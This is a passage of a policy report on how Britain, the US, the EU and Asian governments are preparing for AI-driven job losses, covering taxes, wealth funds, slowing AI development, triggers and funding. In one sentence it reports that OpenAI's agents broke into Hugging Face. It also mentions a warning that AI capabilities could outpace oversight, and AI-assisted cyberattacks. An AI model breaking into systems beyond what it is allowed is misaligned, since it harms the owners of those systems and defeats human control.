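The welfare writer Matt Bruenig sees less need for new ideas. In *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* (2026), he argues that governments already know how to support people without jobs, because most people, including children and pensioners, don't have one. In Britain, for example, about 34 million of 69 million people work, so 100 workers support about 103 others. If 1.8 million people lost their jobs permanently, 100 workers would support about 115. A rich economy could manage that, particularly if AI made it richer. The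 harder part is raising the money once much of the income has moved from wages to profits, some of them abroad.

AI executives disagree about cash payments. Knight (2026) reports in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks long-term income support will probably be necessary if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. OpenAI's Sam Altman no longer thinks that fixed payments alone would be enough. Former White House adviser Gene Sperling objects to making income the main goal and proposes economic dignity instead in *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*. Neither cash payments nor retraining for jobs that don't exist can replace the purpose and company that people get from work.

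### Taxes on capital and on AI use

Governments need to fund most of these policies while wages, their main tax base, shrink. AI Frontiers lists three options: higher taxes on consumption, higher tax rates for the most profitable multinational companies, and "token taxes" on the use of AI. AI companies usually measure and charge for their services by the token, which is a piece of text.

A decade ago Bill Gates proposed a tax on robots that would both slow automation and pay for retraining. These aims conflict, because a tax high enough to stop automation raises no money from it. Either aim is also hard to achieve alone, as the earlier example of the British bank shows. When the bank replaces its £30,000 clerk with a £2,000 AI service, the government loses £4,800 in revenue. A 100% tax on the service adds only £2,000 to the bank's costs, so the clerk still loses her job. The government then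 collects that £2,000 plus 15% of the bank's remaining £26,000 saving, for a total of £5,900, which is still less than the £9,000 it used to collect on her wage. The tax rate would have to be about 280% to make up the whole loss and about 1,400% to save the job.

Such rates would also penalize a hospital that uses AI to help its doctors. A tax that applied only when AI replaced someone would avoid this, but it wouldn't apply to a new company that used AI for payroll and had never employed a payroll clerk. New York legislators have introduced bills that would tax companies for replacing workers or withhold subsidies from them, and these bills would face the same problem of defining replacement.

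A tax on profits doesn't require governments to identify AI. Amodei suggests taxing the relevant companies or raising the tax on capital gains. Countries that produce AI could do this more easily than Britain, which would need American cooperation to tax the profits of American AI companies. That cooperation may be hard to get. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, but in 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt American multinationals from important parts of it.

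Land and radio frequencies can't be moved abroad, so a country that imports its AI could tax them more heavily without other countries' agreement. If AI made the economy much richer, sites for housing and data centres would probably gain value, and a land tax would capture part of that gain for the public. Homeowners who had lost their wages would struggle to pay the tax, though, unless they could defer it until they sold their homes.

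### Owning the wealth

If most income goes to capital, governments could give everyone some capital. A public fund could own shares in AI companies and pay dividends, as Alaska's fund pays dividends from oil wealth, or each citizen could have their own investment account. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) proposes accounts for every American, and Powell and Jung recommend "sovereign AI funds". Altman has suggested "universal basic compute", a share of computing power for each person.

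Trammell and Ho's *Controlling the capital after AGI* compares universal benefits separately from ways to raise the revenue. For ownership, the outcome depends almost entirely on how the revenue is raised. Suppose Britain puts 1% of GDP, about £30 billion, into a fund every year. The fund earns 5% after inflation and eventually pays out 4% of its value a year.

| Years of saving | Value of the fund | Annual payment per adult |
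|---|---|---|
| 5 | £166 billion | £121 |
| 10 | £377 billion | £274 |
| 30 | £1,993 billion | £1,450 |

The payment is far too small to live on, even after thirty years. Norway's fund is now worth around two trillion dollars, but it began receiving money in 1996 and belongs to fewer than six million people. AI Frontiers reports that the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson want governments to start experimenting with "universal basic capital" now, because spreading ownership would take decades.

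A fund could still be useful as insurance. If AI replaced most workers and profits soared, shares in AI companies might rise steeply just when people most needed money. A stake of £50 billion that grew tenfold could pay each British adult about £360 a year. A fund would also solve part of an importing country's problem, because Britain can buy American shares even if it can't tax American profits. But share prices already reflect much of what investors expect, and a government that bought at the top of a boom could lose the money.

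Some proposals would make AI companies hand over shares for free. This would make the fund grow faster, but it would in effect be a large tax on the companies, and only the countries where they are based could easily impose it. AI Frontiers argues that ownership is more secure than a basic income because it doesn't need continuing political support. This argument applies better to personal accounts than to a public fund, which a later government could spend.

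### Slowing AI development itself

The brakes Brookings describes slow job automation but let AI keep improving. A more drastic proposal is to slow AI's improvement itself. *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026) reported in July that calls for a moratorium on new data centres were becoming mainstream among Democrats in the House of Representatives.

The case for slowing down rests on AI changing faster than governments do. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writes that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to "the full country of geniuses" in the several years that Congress can take to act. With more time, a government could build a payment system and people could retrain while there were still job openings. In the earlier unemployment example, displacing 12% of workers over two years raises unemployment to 11.1% if people find jobs at half the usual rate. Displacing them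 over four years raises it to 9.4%, or to 5.0% if the slower pace lets people find jobs at the usual rate. Slowing down would also give developers more time to find out whether their systems were misaligned, which income policies cannot do.

A worldwide freeze on computing power could greatly slow software progress. In the growth model for AI research, when labour and chips matter equally, ten doublings of software take five years if the supply of chips keeps growing and about fifteen if it stops growing. The effect would be smaller if laboratories could do more with the chips they have, as some critics of the model expect.

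A moratorium in one country would achieve much less than an international one. Companies could build elsewhere or put new chips in existing data centres. Rival governments could also catch up, and Take-Off describes fear of falling behind leading both the United States and China to neglect safety. A moratorium might also lead to a sudden advance when it ended, because researchers would have kept finding better methods and companies could apply several years of ideas to new chips at once.

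Delay has drawbacks even if every country takes part. Patients would wait longer for medicines that AI could help discover, and workers would gain nothing unless governments used the time to prepare. A slower pace also does not create new jobs, so displaced workers who would never find another job would still lose theirs, only later. Powell and Jung, who want governments to direct AI towards public goals, worry that public anger will lead to data-centre moratoriums or outright bans that hinder this.

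The case for slowing AI depends on how quickly jobs would otherwise be lost. Acemoglu told Guggenheim that AI would probably displace 10% of jobs within the next decade. That is close to the slow case in the unemployment example, in which the rate rises by less than half a percentage point, and it would be a weak reason to hold back the technology. If the same losses came within two years, the reason would be much stronger, but there would be little time to negotiate a slowdown. An international agreement would have to be ready beforehand, with a trigger based on AI capability, because unemployment would rise too late to serve as one. Britain could help negotiate such an agreement, but by itself it can only slow AI adoption by its own employers.

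## What governments have done to prepare

Governments have done more to study AI's effect on jobs than to help the people who might lose them. By December 2026 Britain had a take-off scenario, a minister for AI and plans for a Cabinet committee on the subject, but most of its new money was for technology and security. The United States and the EU already had triggers in law, but lawmakers wrote them for recessions and AI model safety.

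A policy usually passes through four stages. Officials study it, a minister announces it, the government funds it, and it comes into force. A displaced payroll clerk benefits only once the policy is in force, so a long list of studies and announcements can make a country look better prepared than it is.

### Britain's new AI bodies

In January 2026 the British government created the AI and the Future of Work Unit inside its technology department. The unit monitors how AI affects the economy and employment, and advises ministers on when they need new policies, according to Bectu's *Government appoints Mike Clancy to new AI and future of work panel* (2026). Its advice does not automatically trigger new policies, because it depends on officials' judgement at the time and ministers can ignore it.

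*New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched* (Markson, 2026) reports that experts from business and trade unions support the unit. IFOW, a British institute that studies the future of work, had recommended a unit at the centre of government and a minister for the subject. The government instead placed the unit in a single department, with a role across the others.

On the day the unit launched, the UK government conceded that the evidence did not yet clearly answer many of the questions that matter most for policy. It wanted the unit to help answer them with better data and more rigorous research.

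A larger body, the AI Economics Institute, is now taking over that task and will absorb the unit and its work programme. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute*, civil servants will work there alongside economists and other specialists from outside government. The institute is modelled on the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI and has more freedom than an ordinary department. It will publish only selected analysis. That could become a problem if ministers ever base a trigger on its figures, because outsiders would need to see them.

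The tax authority's payroll records could supply some of the missing data. Unlike ADP's American records, which cover only its clients' employees, they cover almost every employee in Britain, so the institute could use them to follow young people's employment month by month. But the records don't show occupations, so researchers would have to link them to other data to compare payroll clerks with plumbers.

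Andy Burnham reorganised the government's work on AI after becoming prime minister in July 2026. Liz Kendall left the government as her technology department faced abolition, according to *Liz Kendall exits government as her tech department faces the axe* (Young, 2026). Kanishka Narayan became Minister for AI and attends Cabinet. Later in July, the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced a Prime Minister's AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance. In November, Burnham said he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

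These changes moved AI policy closer to the prime minister. They also mean a minister, a taskforce, an institute and a Cabinet committee all have a part in the response. A government preparing for a take-off would still have to decide which of them confirms that emergency payments should start.

Freedman (2026) reports in *What's Plan B?* that Burnham told MPs in November he had needed persuading to put an AI minister in the Cabinet and was now "extremely relieved" that he had done so. He changed his mind over about four months.

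### The hearing on 30 November

Burnham made that admission to the Liaison Committee, the group of House of Commons committee chairs that questions the prime minister. Three days earlier, hackers had attacked the computer systems of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. The committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026) records him saying that the speed and nature of the attack indicated the use of AI. He said that officials had followed a rehearsed plan and taken services offline, that regular payments had continued, and that there was no evidence the attackers had taken personal data.

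However, people could not make new claims or update existing ones online. That is a serious weakness in a take-off, because a long outage would leave newly displaced workers without payments, even though existing claimants would still get theirs. Preparing a payment system therefore means having a second way to register people, such as by phone or in local offices, with enough staff to handle a sudden rise in claims.

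Burnham also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of the rise may have come from organisations getting better at recognising them.

His main announcement concerned a letter from the AI Security Institute, dated the day before the hearing. The institute wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. It was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The same evening, the government published a two-page letter from Burnham to the committee, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026).

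In June the Government Office for Science presented the AI research feedback loop as part of one possible future, without saying how likely it was. Five months later the institute, another part of government, warned the prime minister by letter that the first step of the loop had begun. The warning fits METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. But the institute said that nobody knows how far the process will go, including whether AI could build better AI without people. It gave no probability or date, so a finance ministry could not use the letter to decide when to start a payment.

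Burnham responded with four principles, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) calls guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

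The four principles address the misalignment in the Take-Off scenario but not the unemployment, since none of them covers jobs, incomes or taxes. If every country adopted them and every developer complied, a take-off would be less dangerous, but employers could still replace people just as fast.

### From principles to rules

The guardrails are proposals for an international agreement. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, for 2027, and Burnham wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of possible standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The Manchester summit is in November 2027, according to Barker (2026) in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*.

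If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about tenfold between the hearing and the summit. Kendall, now a backbench MP, supports putting AI at the heart of the presidency but argues that the work can't wait until then. In *Prepare or decline*, Kendall (2026) also doubts that Britain could deal with the most serious risks through its own laws, because the most powerful models are in the United States and China. That is a good argument for diplomacy but a weaker one against a British law on reporting incidents, since such a law could cover any company that sells AI to British customers.

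So far the government has relied on cooperation. Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the AI Security Institute's help with testing. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before the hearing. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) records him telling MPs that some in the industry thought intervention was needed. Liam Byrne, the committee chair who questioned him, pointed out that Anthropic had recently removed much of an outside evaluator's evidence before publication. A company can support regulation in general and still withhold information that the rules would require it to disclose.

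In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, had already written to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. She also asked what companies had to report and whether that was adequate (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). A month later ministers were still struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

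The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is further along. It would toughen security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend those rules to data centres, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. At the time of the hearing it was not yet law, and it did not settle whether the rules should cover government services, including the department that attackers had just struck. Ministers promised an amendment that would commit them only to reviewing that question.

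### Where Britain's money has gone

The UK government has put far more new money into building AI and defending against it than into helping workers adapt. Kendall cites a £500 million fund for British AI companies and a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware. The Prime Minister's Office lists £500 million in the 2026 Budget for cyber defences, testing advanced AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. Computer Weekly's *UK government pumps £200m into AI skills and adoption* (2026) reports a fund that trains businesses and helps them adopt AI. Gresham College's *Professor Daniel Susskind advises Government’s new AI and Future of Work Unit* describes a £27 million scheme that includes free AI courses for every adult.

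| Purpose | Funding |
|---|---|
| British AI companies and hardware | £1.6 billion |
| Testing advanced AI, and cyber defences | £700 million |
| AI skills and adoption in businesses | £200 million |
| Scheme with free AI courses for adults | £27 million |

These sums cover different periods and leave out other programmes, so they show priorities rather than a total budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) set out similar aims in October: spreading the opportunities of AI, helping British AI firms grow and protecting the country from threats.

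Sessions in the free courses can take about 20 minutes and cover tasks such as drafting text and administrative work. They could help a payroll clerk use AI in her current job but would do little for her if AI took over that job, and neither the courses nor the business fund would replace her wage. Even if only 1% of employees lost their jobs, the wage insurance scheme in the earlier example would cost £2.6 billion, more than ten times the combined cost of these two programmes.

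In Britain, Universal Credit is a legal entitlement, so spending on it rises without a new decision when more people qualify. That makes it the most useful measure Britain has in place for a sudden loss of jobs, although its limits on savings and partners' incomes would exclude many office workers.

### The ten-year plan

Burnham's government is preparing a ten-year plan for the country. In November, PoliticsHome's *PM Confirms His Ten-Year Plan Will Be Published Before Christmas* (2026) reported that it was due within weeks. Freedman describes a late effort to add AI policies to the plan.

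Kendall wants AI to be considered throughout the plan and the next spending review. She says AI has not been a top priority for the government so far, presumably including during some of her own time in office. She thinks one AI minister can't lead the change alone now that there is no dedicated technology department. She recalls that every department had a Brexit minister when Britain left the EU, and proposes that each should now have an AI minister with a published strategy and a claim to funding in the spending review.

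This would help with problems that cross departments, if someone checked that the strategies were compatible. Kendall also says jobs are arguably a more immediate concern than the existential risks that have dominated recent debate. Yet her most detailed proposals are for investment in British AI firms and government contracts for them, which would create some jobs, but not necessarily for the people who lose theirs.

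The Institute for Government's *Andy Burnham's 10-year plan* (2026) argues that the plan needs "delivery architecture" to drive change across government. For income support in a take-off, that would mean a named minister, a tested payment system, a budget and a deadline for having each in place. The think tank's *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* (2026) also treats preparation as a task for the whole government.

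A plan that starts in 2027 would run until about 2036. In the Take-Off scenario, AI overtakes experts in 2029, before the plan is a third complete. Ministers could allow for that by testing each large commitment against the five official scenarios and setting dates to revise the plan.

A recent report on youth unemployment by the former health secretary Alan Milburn shows why such tests matter. Freedman observes that Milburn assumes plenty of jobs will be available. Milburn acknowledges that AI could have a large effect but offers no alternative if it does. His recommendations might work well in Augmented Growth but fail in Take-Off, where entry-level recruitment collapses.

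### American studies and an old trigger

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) recommended that the Labor Department create a research hub on AI and the workforce to analyse data on jobs and plan for a range of possible effects. The plan also recommended that the department use existing funds to retrain workers displaced by AI. The department can begin this without waiting for Congress, but it can spend only what other programmes leave over.

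The United States also has fewer tools than it used to. Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse in July 2022, and the Labor Department stopped approving new groups of workers for it. Reviving it would require a new law.

Some members of Congress first want better information about how AI affects jobs. In November 2025, Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many people they had dismissed, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many posts they had left empty. Counting empty posts would be valuable because employers have so far adjusted mainly by hiring less. But companies would have to judge the cause themselves, and they might blame AI for ordinary cuts or avoid mentioning it for fear of public anger. The bill will lapse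 if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

American law already contains a trigger for income support. Under the Extended Benefits programme, created in 1970, states pay unemployment benefit for up to 13 more weeks when unemployment is high. The basic test uses the insured unemployment rate, which is the share of insured workers claiming ordinary unemployment benefit. This rate must average at least 5% over 13 weeks and be at least 120% of its average for the same weeks in the previous two years.

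This trigger works whatever caused the unemployment, but it assumes that unemployment rises and then falls. Suppose that AI pushes a state's rate from 3% to 5.5%, where it stays:

| | Rate | Average of the two previous years | Rate compared with that average | Extra weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 5.5% | 3% | 183% | Yes |
| Second year | 5.5% | 4.25% | 129% | Yes |
| Third year | 5.5% | 5.5% | 100% | No |

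The extra payments stop in the third year, although unemployment is as high as before. Congress faced this problem after the 2008 financial crisis and temporarily let states compare the rate with those of three earlier years. States can also choose other tests, including one that starts payments when the rate reaches 6%, whatever it was in earlier years.

The rate also leaves out many of the people a take-off would affect. Graduates who have never had a job can't claim benefits, so they aren't counted. People whose ordinary benefits have run out aren't counted either, so the rate can fall while they are still out of work. A trigger based on the share of people in work would avoid both problems.

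### A task force with a chip maker

The most detailed recent American proposals came from outside government, from a task force on AI and jobs set up by the chip maker NVIDIA and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit that makes recommendations on American competitiveness. SCSP's *AI & the Future of Work* lists Warner and the Republican senator Mike Rounds as two of the task force's four co-chairs. The other two represent NVIDIA and SCSP, and one of the members comes from OpenAI.

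The partners announced the project in October 2025. SCSP's *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* (2026) warned that the country could not wait for certainty before acting. The task force's final report appeared in December 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026) summarises its 19 recommendations, which cover labour-market data, access to AI, education, help for workers and the sharing of economic gains. In current data, the task force found no mass unemployment caused by AI and mixed evidence on hiring.

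It calls on governments, companies, schools, unions and charities to "design or implement" the recommendations, ideally within 12 to 24 months. The 24 months would end in December 2028, just before AI overtakes experts in the Take-Off scenario. But a government could meet that deadline with only a design. If it then needed two more years to pass a law and build a system, the first payments would arrive at the end of 2030. No government has enacted any of the recommendations or confirmed funding for them.

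The proposal for better data would be useful however fast AI improves. The Labor Department would lead a partnership that combines government, state, business and education data on AI adoption, hiring and wages. Current measures are uncertain. The survey found that AI assisted with 6.3% of working hours in May 2026, but a tracker's August update put the figure at 5.3%. The update also put the share of workers using generative AI at 40.5%, compared with the earlier estimate of about 45%. AI use may have fallen, or the figures may vary between surveys. If a government had set a trigger at 6%, it could have been met in May and looked like a false alarm by August.

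The task force also proposes paid residencies for people starting their careers. It argues that companies hesitate to train employees who may leave, and that automation could remove the routine work through which junior staff learn. A hypothetical example shows how these problems combine. Suppose training a new employee costs a firm $10,000. An employee who stays brings in an extra $12,000 later, but half leave as soon as their training ends, so the firm expects $6,000 on average. If the trainee also does routine work worth $5,000, the firm gains $1,000 and hires her. If AI can do that work for almost nothing, the firm would lose about $4,000, so it doesn't hire anyone.

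A subsidy of a little over $4,000 would make the job worthwhile again. A residency scheme could therefore do a lot of good if AI replaced only beginners' work. In a take-off, AI would do the experienced employee's work too, and the $12,000 that justified the training would disappear.

Other proposals for workers include changes to unemployment insurance, adjustment assistance for people displaced by AI, personal learning accounts and help with moving house. An "AI Prosperity Fund" would pay for training, job transitions and programmes that encourage employers to keep staff. The money might come from existing workforce budgets, the AI industry or other government revenue, but the task force specifies neither an amount nor a way of raising it.

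NVIDIA, which sponsors the task force, would benefit from several of its recommendations because they would increase demand for chips. These include subsidised AI accounts and usage credits for students and small businesses, wider access in rural schools and libraries, and more federally supported AI infrastructure. None of the measures EconoTimes describes would slow automation or specifically tax the use of AI. Wider access may still be good policy, since small firms and rural areas could otherwise fall behind, but the task force is not the best judge of how much AI people need, because its sponsor sells the technology.

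### Europe's two tools

Under the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, a model counts as a possible "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must then tell the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties are separate from the ones for high-risk AI systems, which the EU has postponed.

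A numerical threshold fixed in law leaves less room for argument than a phrase such as "highly capable". But this one is based on the computing power used in training, and the AI research feedback loop could improve AI without increasing that. If better software made training ten times as efficient, a developer could use 10²⁴ operations to build a model that once would have needed 10²⁵, and the automatic duty to notify would not apply. The Commission can add such a model to the list itself, but only after finding out how capable it is. The threshold also applies to one model at a time, so it can't show whether overall progress is accelerating.

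The EU's European Globalisation Adjustment Fund helps pay for training, job-search advice and business start-ups for workers after large layoffs, including those caused by automation. A country can generally apply only if at least 200 people lose their jobs within a few months. Unfilled posts do not count as layoffs, so 500 junior posts left empty across a hundred firms would not qualify.

The fund is also small. Since 2024 its annual limit has been €30 million at 2018 prices. If 1% of the EU's roughly 200 million workers lost their jobs in a year, the fund could spend €15 on each. They would still have support from national governments, which pay for most help for the unemployed, but the EU could contribute little to a country that lost many jobs at once.

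### Laws and payments in Asia

South Korea also bases safety requirements on computing power. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks and monitor safety incidents. The government set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, but it can also miss models that become more capable without more computing power.

Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, created an AI headquarters led by the prime minister, with all Cabinet ministers as members. Kendall proposes a similar body for Britain. The law promotes AI research and adoption and imposes no fines. The headquarters could coordinate a response to a take-off, but the law does not specify what that response would be.

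China's government is trying to speed up AI adoption. In August 2025 its State Council set a target for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It also told officials to assess the risks to employment and to favour uses of AI that create jobs. If China met the targets, some of the adoption delays that protect workers elsewhere would be shorter there, so officials would need to act quickly on those assessments.

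Since April 2025, Singapore's SkillsFuture Jobseeker Support scheme has offered up to S$6,000 over six months to people who lose their jobs involuntarily and earned no more than S$5,000 a month on average. Recipients must look for work or train. The maximum monthly payment starts at S$1,500 and falls to S$750 from the fourth month. Falling payments encourage people to find work quickly, which makes sense when there are jobs. In a take-off, people would search for longer, so their support would shrink and then end while they were still looking. Singapore could change the amounts faster than most countries could build a scheme, because its system already exists.

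### International steps

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight for managing AI risks within a year, Al Jazeera reported. His deadline falls in the same month as the Manchester summit, so governments could use one negotiation to advance the other.

Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Faster alerts could still help, since the Australian government did not hear about the Medicare breach for 83 days. But an agreement without the two leading AI powers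 can't end the race that makes safety worse in the Take-Off scenario.

### How the preparations compare

In early December 2026, Britain had gone further than the United States and the EU in describing a take-off, but they were ahead of Britain in having measurable triggers. Those triggers would extend unemployment benefit or impose safety duties, and neither type would start a new income payment for people displaced by AI.

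| | United Kingdom | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off scenario | Published in June 2026 | Action plan recommends planning for a range of effects on jobs | No official one known |
| Responsible body | AI minister and planned Cabinet committee; AI Economics Institute for evidence | Labor Department for jobs | European Commission for AI safety; member states for most support to workers |
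| Indicators | Future of Work Unit monitors AI's effects on jobs | Official job statistics; wider data partnership only proposed | Computing power used in training; serious incidents |
| Funded support for workers | Universal Credit; AI courses and business training | Unemployment insurance; retraining from existing funds | Adjustment fund of €30 million a year at 2018 prices, besides national benefits |
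| Agreed trigger | None announced | High unemployment extends benefits, whatever the cause | 10²⁵ training operations start safety duties; none known for income support |
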